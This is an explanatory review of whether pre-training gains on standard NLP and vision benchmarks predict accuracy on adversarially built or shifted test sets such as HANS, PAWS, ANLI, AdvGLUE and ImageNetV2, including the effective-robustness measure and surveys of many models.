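# Do pre-training gains on standard benchmarks predict accuracy on adversarially constructed test sets?

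## The question, the kinds of test set, and how prediction is measured

Pre-training means training a machine-learning model on a large, general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. It raises scores on standard benchmarks, the public test sets on which researchers compare models, and almost every strong language model now begins with it. But a model can get a high benchmark score by exploiting patterns peculiar to the benchmark's data, and such a score is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Researchers have therefore built adversarially constructed test sets, which are fixed collections of examples that people or programs wrote, selected or altered so that models would get them wrong. Some models with near-human benchmark scores do worse than random guessing on these sets. The question is whether the benchmark gains from pre-training predict accuracy on adversarially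 constructed test sets.

### One task and its benchmark

The evidence comes from many language and vision tasks, but one, natural language inference, is enough to introduce the terms. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) presented the most widely used benchmark for the task, MultiNLI, or MNLI. It contains 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, about 393,000 of them for training. Crowd workers wrote each hypothesis in response to a premise. The three labels occur equally often, so guessing scores about 33%.

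*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes two test sets for MNLI. The "matched" set takes its text from the same sources as the training pairs, and the "mismatched" set takes it from other sources. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and it is what people usually mean by a benchmark score. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and its test data.

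Google pre-trained BERT, a language model it released in 2018, largely by having it fill in hidden words in 16 gigabytes of text from books and Wikipedia, with no inference labels. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, here the MNLI pairs. It normally adjusts every weight in the model, though a variant called linear probing takes less computation because it trains only the final layer.

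Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, isolated the effect of pre-training by fine-tuning the same architecture from random weights and from BERT's pre-trained weights. Accuracy on MNLI was 67.9% from random weights and 84.5% from BERT's. RoBERTa-Large, a bigger model of the same design with ten times as much pre-training text, reached 89.1%. Researchers disagree about whether gains like these predict accuracy on adversarially constructed test sets.

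Part of such a gain could come from a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The best-studied shortcut in MNLI is word overlap. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 counterexamples, pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. Because there are so few counterexamples, training penalizes a model very little for always following the rule.

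### Four ways to build an adversarial test set

The most direct way to build an adversarial test set is to pick a shortcut and write items against it. McCoy and colleagues did this in HANS for word overlap and two narrower versions of it. One item pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the hypothesis does not follow. HANS contains 30,000 such sentence pairs generated from templates, with a vocabulary chosen so that implausible events cannot give the answer away. It has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and chance is 50%. Half the items agree with the shortcut, so a model that always follows it scores 50% overall but 0% on the counterexamples.

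Adversarial filtering starts from an existing dataset and removes the examples that are easy for some model, without adding new ones. The adversary model is the model whose mistakes guide the building of a test set. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied a filter called AFLite to SNLI, an older inference dataset based on image captions. The filter removed a pair in which a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." It kept "People are throwing tomatoes at each other", paired with the hypothesis that the people are having a food fight. Both are entailments, but the tomato pair shares almost no content words and takes some knowledge of the world. Examples can also be hard because their labels are questionable. In another pair that the filter kept, an older gentleman speaks at a podium and the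 hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". The official label is neutral, though many readers would call it entailment.

A variant of filtering replaces easy material instead of deleting it. In *HellaSwag* (2019), by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, a model has to choose the true continuation of a short text from four candidates, three of them machine-written. In each round of construction, a newly trained classifier learned to spot the machine-written endings, and the program replaced the easily spotted ones with others. People scored 95.6% on the finished test set. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, against a chance level of 25%, and was the best model of the time even though it had served as the filter.

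In model-in-the-loop collection, people try to write examples that a model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. If the model answered correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it answered wrongly, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. One passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand fighting, in contrast with ranged ones. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model labelled it an entailment.

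The test set from this procedure, known as ANLI, contains only verified model errors. The adversary in the first round was a BERT-Large model that scored 86.7% on matched MNLI data and 86.4% on mismatched data, so its accuracy barely fell on new genres of text. It scores 0% on the first-round ANLI test set because Nie and colleagues kept only examples it got wrong. Of all the examples that workers wrote in that round, just 18% were verified errors. A model can therefore score zero on such a set while withstanding most attempts to fool it.

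The remaining method alters existing items by automatic search. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), deletes each word of a sentence in turn to find which deletions most reduce the model's confidence in the right label. It then replaces the most influential words with near-synonyms of the same part of speech until the model's answer changes, while limiting how much the sentence's overall meaning may change. For a premise about two small boys in blue soccer uniforms, changing the hypothesis "The boys are in band uniforms" to "The boys are in band garment" flipped BERT's answer.

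A search like this is a model-specific attack if it is run separately for each model, and it leaves no common test for comparing models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used such searches to build a fixed test set in *Adversarial GLUE*. They attacked versions of BERT and RoBERTa, kept the altered items that every version got wrong, and had people check them. In one of the remaining items, the only change is a misspelling of "matching" as "mathcing" in the premise. The test set, AdvGLUE, covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding benchmarks. It contains about 4,200 automatically generated items and about 750 human-crafted ones.

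Automatically altered items may no longer have the right label. Jin and colleagues had people label 100 altered SNLI sentences, and the labels matched those of the originals 85% of the time. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution methods and found that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed failed to preserve meaning. The two figures are compatible, since a substitution can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label, but the second is a reason to distrust any automatically altered set that people have not checked.

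Wang and colleagues did check their candidates, and discarded about 90% of them. That figure overstates how many were faulty, because it includes candidates discarded only because they did not fool the other models. For word-level changes on the sentiment task, these made up 62% of all candidates, and another 16% were discarded because they altered too many words. People rejected a further 12%, roughly half of those they reviewed.

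### What "predicts" can mean

The claim that a benchmark score predicts adversarial accuracy can mean at least three things. The claim about level is that a model with a given benchmark score, say 90%, will have a particular accuracy on the adversarial set, say 55%. The claim about ranking is that, of two models, the one with the higher benchmark score will also do better on the adversarial set. The claim about gain is that a change to a model that raises its benchmark score, such as more pre-training, will also raise its adversarial accuracy. A buyer choosing between two finished models needs only the ranking. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs the level, and a developer deciding how to use next month's computing budget needs the gain.

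The claims can come apart in a handful of models. These are average scores from Wang and colleagues, in order of GLUE score:

| Model (largest version tested) | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |

GLUE scores poorly predict the level of AdvGLUE scores, since five models within three points of one another on GLUE are spread over 19 points on AdvGLUE. They predict the bottom of the ranking, where BERT is last on both, but not the top, where ELECTRA falls from first to fifth. ELECTRA's accuracy drops from about 91% to 15% on matched MNLI and from 90% to 23% on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, yet it is among the best of the six models on paraphrase detection.

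The table gives more reason to think that gains on GLUE predict gains on AdvGLUE. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but much more pre-training text, scores 5.7 points higher than BERT on GLUE and 16.5 points higher on AdvGLUE. But the table covers only six models, and the altered items in AdvGLUE had already fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which lowers the scores of those two models in particular.

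### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on a shifted test set reflects both how good a model is in general and how well it handles the shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, a drop of 5 points. The second scores 90% and 76%, so it is one point more accurate on the shifted test despite dropping 14 points. A fairer comparison would measure each model's shifted accuracy against the level expected from its standard accuracy.

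Surveys of hundreds of models supplied such an expectation when they found that, on many distribution shifts, the two accuracies fall close to one straight line after rescaling, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Taori and colleagues used the line to define effective robustness: a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give the version that suits questions about pre-training, because they fit the line only to models trained from scratch:

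effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(benchmark accuracy) + b)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, the probit function. The probit turns an accuracy into a number with no upper or lower limit. For example, 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 97.7% becomes 2. The constants a and b are the slope and intercept of the line that best fits the baseline models on this scale. Φ then turns the line's prediction back into an accuracy, so the final subtraction is in percentage points.

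Accuracy is rescaled because it cannot exceed 100%, whereas a straight line in plain percentages eventually would. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the trends substantially more precise on this scale. Taori and colleagues used the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which has a similar shape. The scale is chosen mainly because it fits well. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports a nearly perfect probit line for a group of image classifiers and suggests that the close fit may be partly coincidental.

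Suppose, as an invented example, that the line on the probit scale is y = 0.9x − 1.0.

| Benchmark accuracy | x (probit) | 0.9x − 1.0 | Predicted shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.04 | −0.07 | 47% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.15 | 56% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.48 | 68% |

A five-point gain on the benchmark predicts a larger gain on the shifted test when the starting accuracy is higher. Going from 85% to 90% predicts a gain of about 9 points, and going from 90% to 95% predicts about 12. A pre-trained model with 90% on the benchmark and 62% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of about +6 points, while one with 95% and 65% has about −3, although its shifted accuracy is higher. According to *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), a good model needs both high effective robustness and high accuracy on the shifted test.

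For this question, effective robustness is the error in predicting shifted accuracy from the benchmark score. A value of zero means that the prediction was exact, and a large value in either direction means that it was far off. Pre-training can still improve shifted accuracy when effective robustness is zero. If it takes a model from 85% to 95% on the benchmark and the model stays on the line, shifted accuracy rises from 47% to 68%. Taori and colleagues also use relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that results from altering a model.

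The number also depends on the choice of baseline models and benchmark. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the usual version "single-ID" because it relies on one in-distribution test set. This is a problem for pre-trained models because they have learned from at least two sources of data, so no single test set is clearly the in-distribution one.

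### How a benchmark gain can miss the adversarial set

A little arithmetic is enough to show that the two scores need not move together. Let 5% of the items in an invented benchmark be counterexamples to some shortcut, and let the adversarial test set contain nothing but counterexamples of the same kind. Benchmark accuracy is then 0.95 times the accuracy on ordinary items plus 0.05 times the accuracy on counterexamples. Take one starting model and two ways of improving it:

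| | Ordinary items | Counterexamples | Benchmark | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88% | 10% | 84.1% | 10% |
| Better on ordinary items | 93% | 10% | 88.9% | 10% |
| Better on counterexamples | 88% | 60% | 86.6% | 60% |

Improving on ordinary items adds nearly five points to the benchmark score and none to the adversarial score, whereas improving on counterexamples adds only 2.5 points to the benchmark score but 50 to the adversarial score. Choosing by benchmark score would therefore favor the model with 10% adversarial accuracy. Only a very high benchmark score guarantees any accuracy on counterexamples. A model scoring 95% could still get every counterexample wrong, while one scoring 97% must get at least 40% of them right.

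In real data the share can be far smaller than 5%. Tu and colleagues found 727 pairs in the MNLI training data in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, but even the higher count is under 0.2% of the total. If the test data have the same share, a model that went from failing all such items to solving all of them would gain less than 0.2 percentage points on the benchmark, which is smaller than many of the differences between published models.

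The arithmetic shows only that the scores can diverge. They could also rise together. If ordinary accuracy rose from 88% to 90% to 92% across three models while counterexample accuracy rose from 10% to 30% to 50%, their benchmark scores would be 84.1%, 87.0% and 89.9%. Each 2.9-point gain on the benchmark would then come with a 20-point gain on the adversarial set, even though counterexamples make up only 5% of the benchmark. The answer therefore depends on whether pre-training that improves a model on ordinary items also improves it on the counterexamples, and by how much, which calculation alone can't establish.

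## Comparisons of a few language models on test sets aimed at a known shortcut

The earliest evidence came from small comparisons, most published between 2017 and 2021. Researchers picked a benchmark with a suspected shortcut, trained a handful of models on it, and tested them on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Language models have improved so much since then that the scores are out of date. But these comparisons shaped the later debate, and two of the test sets, HANS and PAWS, come up throughout it.

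### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and every answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. Its usual measure is F1, which gives partial credit when a model's answer shares some words with the correct one. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that models were often just finding a sentence that shared words with the question. To test this, they ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

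One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. One of the models correctly answered John Elway, who is named in the accompanying paragraph. The same model answered Jeff Dean when the paragraph also included the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

A program produced these sentences by replacing names, numbers and other key words in the question, making up an answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and discarded sentences that conflicted with the true answer. In the main version of the test, AddSent, the program tries up to five sentences on each model and keeps the most damaging one, so the test differs between models. AddOneSent adds one randomly chosen sentence, which is the same for every model.

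The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 on ordinary questions to 36.4 on AddSent and 46.6 on AddOneSent. Human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 on AddOneSent. The models' ordinary scores roughly predicted their ranking on AddOneSent. The model with the highest ordinary score (81.1) scored 49.8 on AddOneSent, while the model with the seventh-highest (78.5) had the best AddOneSent score, 56.0. The correlation between the two scores is 0.81 across all sixteen models, but it drops to 0.56 without one weak baseline that had an ordinary score of 50.4.

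A high score on such a test, like a high benchmark score, can fail to carry over to slightly different data. When Jia and Liang retrained one model on paragraphs with distracting sentences, its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. The retrained model scored only 39.2 when they put the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different made-up answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers.

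All sixteen models predate BERT, so their scores are evidence about benchmark gains in general, not about pre-training. BERT-based models later did better. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that a version of BERT scored highest in its comparison on both AddSent and AddOneSent, but attributes this largely to the model's higher score on ordinary questions. The score of a different model, which used a dictionary-like database of word meanings, dropped less between the ordinary and the adversarial questions. BERT's benchmark gain therefore carried over to the adversarial questions, but with little or no added robustness.

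### How HANS and PAWS were built

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The subsequence shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails when the premise is "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis is "The actor danced". The constituent shortcut, the narrowest of the three, is to assume that a premise entails every complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails when the premise is "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and the hypothesis is "The artist slept".

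Each of the three versions has ten templates, and each template produced 1,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right label for five of the templates and the wrong one for the other five. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the MNLI training data, so that unfamiliar grammar could not explain a failure. They counted an answer of "contradiction" or "neutral" as non-entailment.

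"Right for the Wrong Reasons", the paper that introduced HANS, tested BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models, and three older models without BERT's kind of pre-training. All four got between 93% and 100% of the items right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, but on the HANS counterexamples it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. The older models scored between 1% and 11% on the counterexamples. BERT came first on both MNLI and HANS, but the other three models ranked differently on the two. SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical structure as input, had the lowest MNLI score, 67%, and the second-best result on the counterexamples.

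HANS also seems to be harder than MNLI for crowd workers. They scored 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in earlier work. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. The shortcut probably did not cause the crowd workers' errors, because they did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%).

PAWS applies a similar idea to paraphrase identification, in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The benchmark is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that only about 1,000 of these pairs use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model can therefore do well by treating two questions with the same words as equivalent. PAWS contains pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

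A program made these pairs by swapping words or phrases of the same grammatical type within a sentence, using a language model to keep the result fluent. People corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five other people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed. They made a second set from Wikipedia sentences, for which they also translated sentences into German and back to get more true paraphrases. The two sets together contain 108,463 pairs.

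Most later comparisons use the Quora part, which has 12,665 pairs, only 677 of them for testing. Only 31.3% of all the pairs are paraphrases, which makes chance harder to define than on HANS. If the test pairs have about the same balance, a coin flip scores 50%, answering "not a paraphrase" every time scores about 69%, and following the shortcut every time scores about 31%.

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP. They then trained the same models again with about 12,000 PAWS pairs added. The accuracies are in percent:

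| Model | QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP only | PAWS, trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT-base | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

The QQP score barely predicts the middle column, where every model is close to what the shortcut alone would give. It predicts the last column well, with only ESIM and BiLSTM out of order. The models that did better on the benchmark thus learned more from counterexamples once they had enough of them. Pre-training was not essential for this, since DIIN, which used only ready-made vectors for individual words, came within about a point of BERT.

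### The same kind of gain, with two outcomes

Tu and colleagues put HANS and PAWS side by side. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI or QQP, five times with different random seeds, and averaged the results. RoBERTa-base is a smaller version of RoBERTa-large. The standard deviation over the five runs was below 2 points, except for BERT-base on HANS (3.4) and RoBERTa-large on QQP (3.1) and PAWS (4.8). The figures are accuracies in percent:

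| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On natural language inference, the five models rank in the same order on MNLI and HANS. From BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, accuracy rises by 4.6 points on MNLI and 14.6 points on HANS. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the HANS examples. If the models get nearly all of that half right, their accuracy on the other half rises from about 25% to about 55%. That is a large improvement, but the best model is still close to chance on those examples.

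The size of the gain on HANS, the adversarial set, is much less predictable than its direction. Pre-training BERT-base added 16.6 points on MNLI and 12.6 on HANS, about three-quarters of a point on HANS per point on MNLI. Moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large added more than three points on HANS per point on MNLI. ESIM, which Tu and colleagues list from earlier work, scored 78.1% on MNLI and 49.1% on HANS. It beat the randomly initialized BERT by ten points on MNLI but did no better on HANS.

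The gains on HANS were also uneven across the three versions of the shortcut. BERT-base averaged 75.8% on the word-overlap items, 59.1% on the constituent items and 52.7% on the subsequence items. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9%. Always answering "entailment" would score 50% on each type.

On paraphrase detection, BERT-base scored 7.8 points higher on QQP and 4.5 points lower on PAWS after the same pre-training. The PAWS drop is large compared with the variation between runs. But the test set has only 677 pairs, so a single score is uncertain by about 3.6 points either way, and more runs would not reduce that uncertainty. It is therefore safer to say that PAWS accuracy did not improve than that pre-training made it worse.

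Another reason not to read much into the fall is that a model scoring below 50% can improve simply by following the shortcut less consistently. A coin flip would beat every PAWS score in the table. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model's confidence separated paraphrases from other pairs, regardless of the cut-off. When their six models were trained on QQP alone, ESIM had the highest PAWS accuracy but the second-worst separation. Differences of a few points at this level are therefore weak evidence of differences in skill.

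*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) reports almost the same results for BERT-base: 84.4% on MNLI and 62.9% on HANS, and 90.9% on QQP and 34.5% on PAWS. The HANS score is less certain than this agreement suggests, because the earlier result for BERT-base was 53.8% with nearly the same MNLI score. Tu and colleagues attributed the difference to their longer fine-tuning, which used 20 passes through the training data instead of the usual three or four. But Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used three passes, so longer fine-tuning probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

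### Removing a cue from an argument task

A benchmark gain can also disappear entirely. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two unstated assumptions, or warrants, connects them. For example, the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" is paired with the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

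*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports that BERT-large scored 77.0% in the best of 20 runs, three points below people with no training in the task. The best runs of two simpler models reached about 59%. BERT-large's score was surprising because the task seems to need knowledge of the world that neither the text nor the 1,210 training examples supply.

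Much of BERT's score came from individual words. In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained the word "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. When Niven and Kao gave BERT the warrants without the claim or the reason, it had no argument to understand, but its best run still scored 71.2%.

To remove the cue, they gave every item a twin in which the claim was negated and the other warrant was correct, so relying on a pattern in the warrants alone gives the right answer exactly half the time. BERT, fine-tuned on the original data, scored 53.3% in its best run on this set, and its median fell from 71.2% to 50.5%. It no longer had any advantage over the simpler models.

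Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The mirrored test supports this conclusion better than their explanation of the six points between 71% and 77% does. They added up differences between best runs and attributed the six points to cues in the reasons and claims. But BERT's median accuracy fell from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% with warrants and reasons, and to 50.3% with warrants and claims. They also found that BERT depended less on "not" than the simpler models did, and inferred that it had found subtler cues. If so, pre-training raised the benchmark score partly by making the model better at exploiting the dataset's flaws.

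### Better results on natural shifts

Pre-training looked better on test sets that were not designed to fool models. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets, with test text that differed from the training text in ways such as the type of review or the source. The pre-trained models were BERT, RoBERTa and their relatives, all transformers, which are neural networks that relate every word in a text to every other.

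Models trained to classify long IMDb film reviews as positive or negative were also tested on short reviews by critics. An LSTM with ready-made word vectors, an older type of network, scored 91.3% on the IMDb reviews and 79.9% on the critics' reviews. BERT-base scored 91.8% and 87.6%. Its lead was therefore only half a point on the benchmark but nearly eight points on the new data.

Models that withstood a natural shift could still fail under an adversarial one. Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT-base on telephone conversations from MNLI, and it scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. The same kind of model failed most of the counterexamples in HANS. Model size also had different effects under the two kinds of shift. BERT-large and BERT-base both lost 4.3 points between the two kinds of film review, but BERT-large scored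 nearly nine points higher on HANS in the results from Tu and colleagues.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial examples, which they considered often remote from practical concerns. Even the claim about ordinary robustness has exceptions. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models on partly noisy data in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found the pre-trained transformers less robust than the older models.

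### Several differences at once

The clear failure on QQP and PAWS is enough to refute the claim that benchmark gains from pre-training always carry over. Explaining why a gain carries over in one case and not in another is much harder with so few models. BERT differs from ESIM in architecture, size and training data, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether BERT's advantage on HANS came from its architecture or from the amount of text it had seen. RoBERTa had more pre-training text than BERT, but also a slightly different pre-training task. Hendrycks and colleagues also left the cause open, but noted that the quantity of text cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the older models used word vectors trained on about 840 billion words and word fragments, while BERT was pre-trained on roughly 3 billion.

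HANS is built from 30 templates and its sentences average about 9 words, while PAWS sentences average about 21 words and vary much more in structure. The standard benchmarks paired with them also contain different numbers of counterexamples to the targeted shortcut, and Tu and colleagues went on to test this difference as the explanation.

Pre-trained BERT and BERT trained from random weights differ only in their starting weights, so comparing them avoids other differences between models. Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, extended this comparison by giving one small RoBERTa-style architecture different kinds of pre-training data. Besides QQP, they used QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Their adversarial version, QNLI-Adv, replaces the sentence with a copy of the question, so the words match perfectly but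 the correct answer is always no.

| Pre-training data | QNLI | QNLI-Adv | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 0.1 | 77.6 | 43.9 |
| Random text with English word-pair frequencies | 59.8 | 53.8 | 77.2 | 42.7 |
| Numbers in nested pairs, like brackets | 79.4 | 1.0 | 80.9 | 43.0 |
| Text in Kannada, a language of southern India | 76.8 | 8.6 | 81.8 | 44.0 |
| English text | 84.5 | 64.8 | 84.6 | 43.0 |

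The first two columns are accuracies and the last two are F1 scores, so the PAWS figures are not comparable with those above. Answering "paraphrase" every time would give an F1 score of about 48 on PAWS if its test pairs have the same balance of paraphrases and non-paraphrases as the whole Quora part. None of the five models reached that score, and pre-training on English again raised scores on QQP but not on PAWS.

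QNLI-Adv is a crude test, because a model that always answered no would score 100%. The model pre-trained on random text did fairly well on it, but Chiang and Lee point out that this model was close to guessing on QNLI itself. The models pre-trained on nested numbers and on English text make a better comparison, because pre-training raised their QNLI accuracy by 17 and 22 points. On QNLI-Adv, the nested-numbers model scored 1% and the English model scored 65%.

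## Surveys of hundreds of models

BERT's gain on QQP did not carry over to PAWS, but results from a handful of models cannot show how often this happens. Several research groups have since tested hundreds of models to see how close to linear the relationship is between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on shifted test sets.

### The trend line for image classifiers

Most of these surveys concern image classification, because researchers have published many trained classifiers. The standard benchmark is ImageNet, in which a model assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 classes after training on about a million labelled examples. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Many of the conditions were synthetic changes such as noise or blur, but the main results come from new, unmodified photographs. One of the new test sets, ImageNetV2, was built by the same procedure as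 the original test set. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects in varied scenes, and two more consist of video frames.

Taori and colleagues fitted the trend line to 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet and without any technique meant to improve robustness. They measured the fit with r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and on one of the two sets of video frames, and 0.83 on the other, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

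Only extra training data lifted models above the trend line on several test sets, and the gains were small. EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million additional images, scored 7.5 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, compared with the 8.6-point drop predicted by the trend line. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images fell slightly below the line. For both models, the benchmark score was still a good predictor of accuracy under distribution shift, despite the extra data.

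Miller and colleagues extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models and to other tasks. These are some of their results, with the fit measured on the probit scale:

| Benchmark | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
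| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs), pre-trained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually scored lower on the shifted data, and a close fit to the line means only that the drop in accuracy is predictable.

Miller and colleagues also varied model size and other training settings, stopped training early, and used as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data. All of these changes moved models along the line. Pre-training did the same in two of three cases, CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. There, models that started from ImageNet weights scored higher on both tests than models trained from scratch but lay on the same line, so the benchmark gain from pre-training predicted the gain on the shifted data.

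On the wildlife photographs, pre-trained models followed a different trend line from other models. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet covers more camera angles than the wildlife training data. That would help with new cameras, but less with satellite images, which are all taken from above. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later gave a more general account of which shifts pre-training helps with.

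Under some shifts, in-distribution and shifted accuracy had no linear relationship. In Camelyon17, models predict whether a tissue sample contains tumor, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital, and pre-training on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. The linear fit was also weak when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning that its pixels varied together as the images' pixels do, R² was 0.93. Even a near-perfect linear fit describes only averages over a test set, and the trend can reverse on some subsets.

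### Question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) ran a similar survey of over 350 language models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They used SQuAD as the benchmark and 15 other question-answering datasets as the shifted tests, with passages from sources such as Reddit, the New York Times, Amazon reviews, medical articles and school science books. The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. All of them build on pre-trained networks, so the survey compares ways of using pre-training, not models with and without it.

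Models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the ordinary way shared one trend line, regardless of architecture. Model size was not strongly related to effective robustness. Two training methods designed to improve robustness did not lift models above the line, and neither did methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights. Differences in pre-training text partly confound the comparison of architectures.

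Models that had not been fine-tuned lay well above the line. In zero-shot use, a model answers a question from the passage alone, with no training on the task. In in-context learning, the input also contains a few solved examples, but the model's weights don't change. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

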